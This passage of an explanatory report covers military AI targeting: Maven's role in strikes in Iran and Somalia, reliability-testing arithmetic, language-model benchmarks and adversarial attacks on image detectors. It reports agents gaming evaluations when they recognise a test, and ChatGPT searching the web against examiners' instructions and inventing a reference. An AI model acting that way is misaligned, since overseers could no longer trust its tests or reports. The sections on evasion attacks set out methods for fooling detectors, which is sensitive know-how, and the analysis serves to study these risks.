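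The White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In the statements AP quotes, neither disputed any particular fact about the school.

#### Was AI to blame?

In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command would not discuss AI's role while the investigation was pending.

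Unnamed sources have since given the press different answers. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt that the area was military. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment and not a finding of the review.

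Bloomberg's account is compatible with both, since it describes Maven as informing a human decision, not as ordering or carrying out the attack. A human probably did make the final call, but that settles very little, because a person also made the final call on the Tornado.

Outdated data can cause deadly targeting errors even when no AI is involved. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. That July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the databases that should have caught the error still listed the embassy at its previous address. An intelligence officer's doubts about the target did not stop the strike. Apart from the software, the reported events at Minab were very similar, including a warning that did not get through.

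AI could still have made the error more likely or more harmful, most obviously by speeding up targeting. Bloomberg's sources said that work on lists of proposed targets now took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. If one record in 500 is out of date, a staff that approves 50 targets a day will hit its first wrong building after about ten days, on average, and may recheck the rest once it learns of the mistake. At the same error rate, a staff that approves 1,000 targets on the first day should expect to hit two wrong buildings before it learns of any mistake. Lawfare similarly argues that bad data probably led to the strike and that AI produces bad results at "unprecedented speed and scale". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a hearing in Washington in September also warned that AI targeting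 may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets.

The other way is misplaced trust, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students without it. They also followed the aid's recommendation about two-thirds of the time when the gauges contradicted it. The students had less training than targeting staff and less at stake, but they had perfectly reliable gauges in front of them. Staff at Central Command had no such gauges, and their equivalent was a fresh satellite image, which someone had to request.

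The Pentagon could resolve much of this by releasing a few records. The most useful would show whether the site was on a target list before Maven ranked it, how long a person looked at it, and whether that person could see how old the entry was. If planners had approved the school by hand years earlier, Maven only repeated an old mistake. If the school was added to the list on the morning of the strike and someone accepted it within a minute, the case against both the software and the way people used it is much stronger.

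According to The Decoder, AI is now supposed to close the gaps that the investigators found. Software that connected the databases could have shown the analyst's note next to the target, which would be an improvement. It would not help with a site that no analyst had written a note about unless it also compared new images with old ones, and somebody would then have to test the judgements it made.

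### Project Maven in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived there, and found no evidence that the system had reduced harm. Shabibi was testing the claim, made by advocates of AI targeting, that it will make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. Maven's models reached Baledogle airbase, where US special forces worked, in December 2017, in one of the system's first deployments. The United States had by then been striking the armed group Al Shabaab and others in Somalia for over a decade, so Shabibi could compare the periods before and after Maven's arrival.

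The second finding is better supported than any claim that Maven caused the increase. The number of US strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified, so the comparison is between two periods, not between strikes with and without AI. Much else changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules on protecting civilians nine months before Maven arrived. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If the number of strikes doubles and the civilian harm per strike falls by a quarter, total harm still rises by half.

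Harm per strike would be a better measure, but it could also mislead. Looser rules let commanders attack in places where they would previously have held back, and local reporters and monitors may have recorded more deaths as the campaign drew attention. A stronger study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but only the Pentagon has the data for that. The existing study rightly places the burden of proof on the advocates, who have better access to evidence and have not produced their own comparison.

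Shabibi also describes a single strike in which Maven's role is clearer. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

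If Barakat is telling the truth, the image model correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat a vehicle near the raid as hostile. No detector of that kind can establish whether a vehicle is hostile.

Maven's models also make detection errors, partly because of distribution shift. Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Shabibi notes that developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, where it does not snow.

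### Boats that stopped

Trials show a different kind of failure, in which the parts work separately but not together. In July 2025, the US Navy was testing uncrewed boats off California when a software fault stalled one. A second boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed in the water. A few weeks earlier, a crewed boat was towing another uncrewed boat when the uncrewed boat's engine suddenly accelerated. The towing boat capsized, and rescuers pulled its captain from the water. Reuters reported both accidents that August, citing a person familiar with them who blamed human error and breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from another supplier. Nothing in the Reuters report suggests that a trained model misread a scene.

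In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a Navy exercise that May in which more than a dozen boats running software from the defence company Anduril rejected their operators' inputs and sat idle. Designers had programmed the boats to idle when something went wrong, but the motionless boats were an obstacle to everyone else in the exercise, and sailors warned that people could die.

Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of testing. This is reasonable, since a trial with no failures was probably too easy. The accidents that happened with a person in the water or a boat under tow are harder to excuse, because the testers had evidently not expected the failure and so had no protection against it. These reports cannot give a reliable failure rate, because companies publicise the trials that go well, journalists hear about only some of the others, and outsiders don't know how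 many trials there were.

### Are such accidents normal?

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have disasters however well people run them. These systems are *interactively complex*, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see, and *tightly coupled*, meaning that each step follows the last too quickly for people to stop and think. Small faults combine before anyone understands them. Adding safeguards may make matters worse, because every safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow distinguished these normal accidents from component failure accidents, in which one part breaks and the results are foreseeable.

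The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory well. Commanders had put launchers on standby as a safeguard after the Tornado, but with the system in automatic mode, an order to prepare the launchers became an order to fire. The towed boat also fits. Minab does not fit very well, because on most accounts the main fault was one wrong record that people had about ten years to correct, and the databases had too few connections rather than too many. But cutting the work from hours to minutes tightens the coupling, so a faster Maven could make a future failure like Minab more similar to the accidents Perrow described.

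Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied US aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck, often at night. By Perrow's criteria a carrier should have frequent serious accidents, but they were rare. The researchers credited continual training, several people watching for the same mistake, and a rule that even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing.

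Scott Sagan tested both views on the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the high-reliability view to do well because the military took such care. Instead, he found a long series of close calls, some of which the organisations had played down or failed to learn from. A clean record may therefore be partly due to luck or poor record-keeping. In 1999, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out a weakness in Perrow's theory too. Nobody can reliably measure complexity or coupling, so it is easy to decide after an accident that the system must have had plenty of both.

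The Gettysburg was escorting an aircraft carrier, the type of organisation that Rochlin and his colleagues had admired. The Navy's investigation blamed rushed training and failed equipment, which roughly fits their theory that such organisations fail when they stop doing the things that kept them safe. This is not very reassuring, because the first things a stretched force cuts are training time, spare parts and staff to double-check work. The reported cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team are another example. An assessor who approves a system because a well-trained crew will catch its errors is also assuming that every future budget will pay for that crew.

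If lapses cause these accidents, restoring the training and the staff should prevent most of them. If Perrow is right about a system, only a change to its structure will help, and the most direct change is to put slack back in. This is easy for fixed targets such as buildings. A naval base will still be there tomorrow, so a planner can require a new satellite image and a second reader before anyone fires at it, and lose very little by waiting. But rules can't create more time for a Patriot crew, which has about a minute to respond to an incoming missile.

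## Measuring reliability

The close calls Sagan describes suggest that a clean safety record can be partly luck. When testers can run a system many times under controlled conditions, they can calculate how long a clean record must be before luck becomes a poor explanation.

### How many clean trials

Suppose the patrol drone may have a serious failure, such as drawing a box around a friendly ambulance, on fewer than one patrol in 1,000. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of one clean patrol is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean patrols in a row is (1 − p)^n. The tester chooses α, the acceptable risk of passing a drone that is too bad, and looks for an n that satisfies

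(1 − p)^n ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.001 and α = 0.05 (95% confidence), the right-hand side is about 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 clean patrols. For small p, 3/p gives nearly the same answer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | Time at ten patrols a day |
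|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 820 years |

The 95% means that a drone that fails on one patrol in 1,000 would pass the test only 5% of the time. If 20 contractors each bring a drone that bad, about one will pass. The figure is easy to misread as the chance that the drone meets its requirement.

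A test can allow one failure if the tester decides this beforehand, but it then needs about 4,740 patrols instead of 2,995. A tester who instead starts again after each failure, until a run of 2,995 patrols has none, will eventually pass almost any system.

### Failure rates too low to test

A tester can realistically check a requirement of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The drone's interlock is harder to check, because safety integrity level 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Verifying that a hazard is "Improbable" under MIL-STD-882E, generally below one in a million, would take about three million trials without a failure. Civil aviation standards require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft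 flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

Two NASA engineers worked out what it would take to test for rates like these. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, started from the fact that software does not wear out. For a given input and internal state, a program is either right or wrong, and the randomness comes from the surroundings, which determine what inputs arrive. If a program handles K inputs an hour and each has probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

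P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

A flight computer that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in a ten-hour mission. To keep the probability of a failure during the mission, P, below one in a billion, the probability of failure on each input, p, must be below about 3 in 10^15. At that failure rate, a test of one computer would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 computers in parallel would still take an average of 114 years.

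Engineers can also estimate reliability by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six bugs, and the trend suggested that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Three teams can also write the program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers find the same problems difficult. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Proving that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing a single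 very reliable program. A drone with two image models would probably have the same problem, since models trained on the same mislabelled photographs would tend to misidentify the same ambulances.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation, starting with an observer who has no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another t hours at

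t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand, and a one in ten chance of another 9,000. An observer with a strong prior belief in the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the belief. In one of the paper's examples, someone who wants to claim a typical life of a million hours after a thousand-hour test has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

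A contractor's good reputation supplies little of that belief. By a similar calculation, a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding again. After ten successes in a row, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

Faster computers have not changed this arithmetic since 1993. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating level 4 software, but that another part of the standard acknowledges how hard it is to show very high reliability that way. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s was more practical. It never let assessors assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed higher reliability had to add a separate safeguard.

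Military reliability requirements are often looser than civil ones because a force also needs sophisticated technology to protect it from the enemy. A failure rate that testers can demonstrate may therefore be acceptable for one drone but not for a whole army. At one serious failure per 1,000 patrols, an army running 500 patrols a day would have a serious failure every two days on average.

### When most alarms are false

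A detector can have excellent test scores and still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose it marks 99% of real targets (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everything else (its specificity), and one object in 1,000 is a real target. Out of 100,000 objects, 100 are targets and the detector marks 99 of them. It also marks 1% of the other 99,900 objects, which adds 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

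99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

Improving sensitivity barely raises the share of detections that are real targets. Even perfect sensitivity brings it only to 9.1%, while raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% increases it to about 50%.

The composition of the test set can hide the problem completely. If half the test images contain a target, 99% of the same detector's alarms will be correct. An operator who learned to trust the boxes on that test set will greatly overestimate how likely a box is to be correct when given eight seconds to judge one over a valley of farm machinery. The Patriot batteries of 2003 had a similar problem, since nearly everything in the sky around them was friendly.

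An independent second check can help a great deal. If another detector with the same scores checks every alarm and makes unrelated mistakes, about 91% of the alarms both raise will be correct. The next video frame is not an independent check, because the same model is examining the same tractor from almost the same angle.

### What the trial count assumes

The calculation of 2,995 patrols is valid only if the trials resemble actual use, each trial is independent of the others, and the system stays the same. All three conditions are hard to meet with a trained model.

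Under distribution shift, the conditions of use no longer match those of the trials. Suppose the tester flies all 2,995 patrols in summer, when the drone fails only once in 1,000. If a fifth of its real patrols are over snow and it fails on 30% of those, its overall failure rate is about 6%, or 60 times the figure in the test report. The 30% failure rate is hypothetical, but it seems plausible given that Maven's rate of correct identification reportedly fell below 30% in snow. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

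Test results are not independent when a test team counts the same evidence repeatedly. Three thousand video frames without a failure could support a failure rate of one in 1,000 if the frames were independent, but they may come from ten flights of 300 frames each. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per flight and ρ is the correlation between results within a flight. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 20 independent trials. Twenty trials without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about one in seven.

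Updates violate the last assumption. Even a repair counts as a change, because it can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards. If the drone's unit receives a new model every month and flies ten patrols a day, each version gets about 300 patrols. A month without failures supports a claim that the failure rate is no higher than about one in 100 patrols. To support a stronger claim from its own patrols, the unit would have to carry evidence over from one version to the next.

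Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that generative models change so often that the Pentagon's traditional "test now, deploy forever" approach is obsolete, and the requirement to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release leaves little time for any other kind of testing. They cite hallucination rates (how often models make things up) of roughly 27 to 85% on short factual questions, but these figures are already out of date because they come from a 2025 benchmark of models that developers have since replaced.

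DARPA proposes "diff testing", which means comparing the behaviour of two versions of a model. It can save part of the old evidence. The new model can be wrong about a scene only if the old model was wrong about it too or the two models disagree, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement.

If the old model passed all 2,995 of its patrols, and the old and new models then draw identical boxes on recordings of another 2,995, the tester can claim with at least 90% confidence that the new model fails on fewer than two patrols in 1,000. Nobody has to label the recordings, and people need to check only the scenes where the models disagree. The method works less well for the headquarters agent, because a language model may word its answer differently each time even when the model is unchanged.

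### What simulation can add

A simulator can run far more trials than any test range could. If one simulated encounter takes a second of computing, 100 computers can run three million in under nine hours. The simulator placed the tank in the scene, so it can also score the drone's answer immediately. This saves time because, as Butler and Finelli observed, checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

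Simulation is especially useful for rare conditions. If snow at dusk occurs on 1% of patrols, a tester would have to fly 100,000 real patrols to see it 1,000 times, but can simulate it 1,000 times in minutes. The tester then multiplies the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs and adds up the results to get the overall failure rate. The frequencies must come from real weather and patrol records.

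Every simulated trial shares the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator gets the way snow reflects light wrong, three million clean runs could all contain the same error, and more runs would not reveal it. The formula would still give a failure rate below one in a million, but that rate would apply only to the simulated world. A sensible check is to recreate some real flights in the simulator, including failed ones, and see whether the drone fails in the same places. DARPA thinks today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict real performance, so it wants testbeds in which an agent's actions change what happens next, along with methods for estimating rare catastrophic failures.

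### Language models in 2026

A language-model agent has to get many steps right in a row. If the headquarters agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and no later step corrects an error, it completes a 40-step task without a mistake only 67% of the time. To complete the whole task correctly 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.97% of the time.

The most careful measurements come from civilian work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files, and the other has simulated customers asking an airline for refunds and booking changes. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made software tools fail at random 20% of the time.

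Their consistency score for a task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because a user can at least predict what it will do. An agent that succeeds in four of the five scores only 0.36.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded an instruction, so two staff officers who ask an agent for the same thing in different words may get work of different quality. The models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely than before. On the research tasks, however, it did not become noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which an officer would need to decide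 which answers to check.

The airline benchmark is also small. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. By the trial-count formula, even a perfect score on 26 tasks could only rule out failure rates above about 11%. Running each task five times shows how much an agent's results vary between runs but does not add new tasks.

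Military evaluations are further from real use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek's model to 72% for Google's. For 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

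Some of this variation comes from the study's design. The researchers used a setting that makes models' answers more varied and shuffled the options every time, although the order seems to have had little effect on the escalation answers. The multiple-choice questions had no correct answers, and there were no human results for comparison, so it is unknown whether generals would have agreed more often. A model can also be consistent without being restrained. Google's model was the most consistent on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

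All the prompts were in English. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, so an allied headquarters working in another language could not rely on the English figures.

The US Army War College gave four commercial models the oral examination that its senior officers take. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026), in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, report that all four passed with each of three faculty panels. The result is impressive as a measure of knowledge but weak as evidence of reliability. If each panel's verdict counts as one trial, three passes rule out only failure rates above 63%. The examiners also knew they were grading AI.

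Their notes on individual sessions are more useful. Gemini's answers became worse and more repetitive after the first question, and one examiner said he would have given high grades on the first answer alone. ChatGPT searched the internet in one round after the examiners had told it not to, and invented a reference to course material it had never received. A headquarters agent might run for hours, and an evaluation that asks each question in a fresh session would miss the kind of decline that Gemini showed.

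Two other benchmarks test narrower military skills. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations, and found critical gaps in accuracy and refusals. *WARBENCH* (2026) covers nine models and 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945. Its results depended heavily on how much information the models received and whether they were compressed to run on smaller hardware. Test results for a full model may therefore not apply to a compressed copy on a field laptop.

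Testing a model may change how it behaves. DARPA warns that capable agents can learn that they are in a test environment and game the evaluation. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) concerns the same problem in judgements about war. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more trials of the same kind will only measure its test behaviour more precisely.

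### The same arithmetic for an attacker

An enemy with a captured drone can use the trial-count formula to work out how many scenes to test to find a failure in its image model. If the model fails on one ordinary scene in 1,000, testing 2,995 scenes gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If it fails on one in a million, the same chance takes about three million scenes, which a computer can test in 50 minutes at 1,000 a second. The search requires only a copy of the model and a large collection of images.

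Suppose the enemy then stages a failing case on a share s of patrols, and the drone fails on those patrols with probability q. The overall failure rate becomes

(1 − s)p + sq,

where p is still the rate that the tester measured. If the enemy can reproduce the case well, q approaches one, because an image model gives the same answer each time it receives the same input. With p = 0.001 and s = 0.1, the drone fails on about 10% of patrols, a hundred times the measured rate. The 2,995 clean patrols provide no information about s or q. Estimating them takes a red team that is trying to make the drone fail. Rabanser and colleagues accordingly state that their reliability scores leave out adversarial attacks.

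Finding an image that makes the system fail is still easier than using it in an attack. Light, distance and angle keep changing, so the camera never receives exactly the same picture twice. The enemy therefore needs a failure that persists through those changes and that soldiers can reproduce in the field.

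## How adversaries deceive a system through its sensors

An evasion attack is any change to what a deployed model senses or reads that makes it give a wrong output. It leaves the model's weights and software unchanged. The change could be a few altered pixels, a printed sheet on a roof, a wooden rocket launcher or a false navigation signal. An enemy who finds an image that fools a drone's model still has to put something like it in front of a moving camera.

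### The attacker's calculation

In the standard version of the problem, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over every δ in S,

where x is the original image, y is the true answer, f is the model and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. S is the set of changes the attacker can make. During training, developers hold the images fixed and adjust the weights to shrink the penalty. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. A partial solution is usually enough. If a tank scores 0.95 and the drone draws boxes above 0.8, any change that lowers the score to 0.79 hides the tank.

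In the best-known digital attacks, S contains tiny changes to every pixel, often too small for a person to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) why these can work. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of a million pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.0001 or −0.0001. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score will lower it by

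1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 1,

which is more than six times the drop needed to take the tank from 0.95 to 0.79. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.001. Real image models are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same thing to happen. A tester who adds random noise to images therefore learns very little about what an attacker could do.

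Changing pixels directly requires access to the computers that carry the video. An intruder with that access could probably do something more destructive, as Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, point out. Everyone else has to alter the scene, so S shrinks to things like paint, printed sheets and netting. The altered object also has to work from many viewpoints, so the attacker maximises an average:

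maximise E[L(f(t(x, δ)), y)] over every δ in S,

where t is a random combination of distance, angle and lighting, and E is the average over all of them.

Attacks succeed much less often when one pattern must work in every situation. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this with simulated overhead images and a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. They allowed only colours that a printer could reproduce. The attack succeeded on all 24 images when each had its own pattern, but on only 42% of them when a single pattern had to work for every vehicle, height and position. Only the single pattern is useful to an enemy, who cannot repaint a truck between video frames.

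### What the attacker needs to know

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which changes raise the penalty. An attacker without the weights can send the model images and study its outputs, or train a substitute model and design an attack on the substitute that may also work on the real model. If it does work, researchers say the attack *transfers*.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues estimated how much an attacker's knowledge helps. Most of them work at RAND, a non-profit research organisation that advises the Pentagon. They trained a small model to sort tiny photographs into ten classes, which it did correctly 73% of the time, and then attacked it repeatedly, assuming five different levels of attacker knowledge.

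| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and model design | 10% |
| Model design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so the attacker who knew nothing did nearly as much damage as the one who knew everything. The test favored the attacker, who could alter every pixel digitally. The photographs are also very uniform, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may have made the substitute model unusually similar to the real one.

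Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation for transfer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered photographs slightly so that a model misread them, for example taking a dog for a cat. They then relabelled each photograph with the model's wrong answer and trained a new model on the result. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new model did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The patterns that made the first model mistake a dog for a cat must have been real features of cat photographs, useful for prediction but too slight for people to notice. Models trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same features, so a pattern that exploits them in one model often works on another.

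*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, describes splinter patterns in ordinary camouflage colours, with the shapes arranged to defeat one detector. The researchers tested the patterns on the clothes of computer-generated people, and nobody has yet made a real uniform with them. In night colours, the detector's average precision (a combined score for finding people and placing boxes around them accurately) fell from 0.70 with a random splinter pattern to 0.26 with the tailored one. Across several generations of the same detector family, the average loss was about 0.37. Recolouring the pattern removed most of the effect, so mud or faded dye might do the same.

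Attacks can transfer much less well between models of different designs. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) covers disguised uncrewed boats. A hull patch hid the boat in 18 to 29% of images when the attacker had partial knowledge of the camera's detection model, but in only 5 to 8% when the model was of a type the attacker had not used. Each rate comes from fewer than 40 images. The patch never made a detector label the boat as something harmless, which an enemy trying to pass as a fishing boat would want.

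### Patches on real vehicles

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du et al., 2021), an Australian study, describes the most successful outdoor test on aerial images. The team put patterned sheets about the size of a large poster on the roofs of three cars, then filmed them from a tenth-floor window 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. When they added the patterns to images by computer, the detector's confidence that a car was present fell by an average of 71% at the street site and 88% at the car park. With printed sheets on the cars, it fell by between 25% and 80%, depending on the car and the light. Patterned strips laid on the ground around a car worked better than roof sheets in the computer-edited images of the street site, but worse in the outdoor tests.

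These were good conditions for an attacker. The researchers knew the detector, designed the sheets using photographs of the same two places, and filmed from fixed heights. In computer tests, random patterns also lowered the detector's confidence, by 29% to 51%. The researchers did not try random patterns on the real cars, so it is hard to tell how much of the outdoor effect came from the sheets' design and how much from covering the roof with paper.

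The attack worked less well in RAND's desert test. Researchers drove a Jeep around a property in California while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They again knew the target models, and patches added digitally to the images cut detection to nearly zero. But the printed patches used in the desert interfered with detection only up to about 100 feet, where the effects included a model detecting the Jeep as two objects. Hartnett and colleagues call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective", but Zhang and colleagues, describing the same test, report the low-altitude effect.

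The detectors were weak, though. None had been trained on that vehicle in that landscape, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The researchers also judged some of the results by eye. The test is good evidence that moving an attack outdoors is hard, but it doesn't show how often one would succeed against a well-trained military detector.

Height had a similar effect in the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues. From nearly overhead, their two-metre printed pattern defeated the pixel-marking model 69% of the time at 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40 metres and 4% above 50 metres. It also stopped working when the camera viewed it from well off to the side. Its success probably depends on how many pixels it covers, so a zoom lens could make the same sheet effective from higher up. This may be why the Australian sheets worked at 60 metres.

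The patrol drone's detector draws boxes instead of marking pixels, and the pattern was much less effective against models of that kind. All four box-drawing detectors missed only a few per cent of vehicles, and an ordinary printed sheet of the same size caused between half and nine tenths of those misses. The best tailored pattern beat the ordinary sheet by 2.6 percentage points. Without this comparison, an attack's reported success may largely reflect the effect of putting any object on a roof.

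Shrestha and colleagues then printed the pattern and photographed it on two die-cast toy vehicles. It failed in all 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights. By the trial-count formula, 21 failures in a row rule out a success rate above 13.3%. The simulation had predicted about 12%, so the sample was too small to show whether the printed pattern works less often than the simulated one. The pattern did succeed once, when photographed from closer than the simulated range.

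Attacks succeeded more often in other tests on miniatures. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73% for camouflage on a 1:18 scale car, about 10% lower than in simulation. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate, but on a small number of photographs of an 18-centimetre plastic car with scenery projected behind it. A model car on a whiteboard doesn't collect dust or kick it up, and both were problems for the Jeep or could easily become problems for a real vehicle.

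### Reflectors, decoys and false signals

Paint has little effect on radar, so adversaries need other ways to deceive it. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes collected along a flight path, and it works at night and through vegetation. Zhang and colleagues simulated the echo from a corner reflector, a cheap metal shape about a foot wide that bounces radar straight back. Placing one on each vehicle cut their detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, but scattering them randomly around the scene had no effect. Retraining the model on images with reflectors raised average precision back to 56%. Reflectors are also conspicuous, because they show up as bright spots.

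Ordinary camouflage can make a vehicle hard to identify without hiding it. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of 303 photographs of military vehicles under branches, netting and multispectral covers, which also disguise a vehicle outside visible light. Most of the vehicles are still plainly visible, but similar types are hard to tell apart. A drone that finds a vehicle but mistakes its type could lead an operator to fire on a friendly one.

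A decoy makes a system detect a target where there is none, the opposite of the error camouflage causes. It can succeed without hiding anything, because it wastes the missiles and attention of the side it fools. If an adversary parks nine convincing dummies for every real launcher and the detector marks all ten, only one detection in ten is correct, however well the model scored on a test set without dummies. RAND's study left decoys for later work, which is an important gap because they are so common in war.

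Adversaries can use false radio signals to corrupt a system's position data. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint signals from several satellites. Jamming is usually detectable because the receiver loses the signals, but spoofing can make it report a wrong position with no sign of trouble. In 2012 a University of Texas team under Todd Humphreys demonstrated this at White Sands Missile Range by sending false signals to a small hovering helicopter drone. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so it dropped towards the ground. A more robust image model would have made no difference, because the drone had calculated correctly from false navigation data.

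### Evidence from the field

Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent six days training a robot's detection system on US Marines who walked around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines had to approach and touch the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them.

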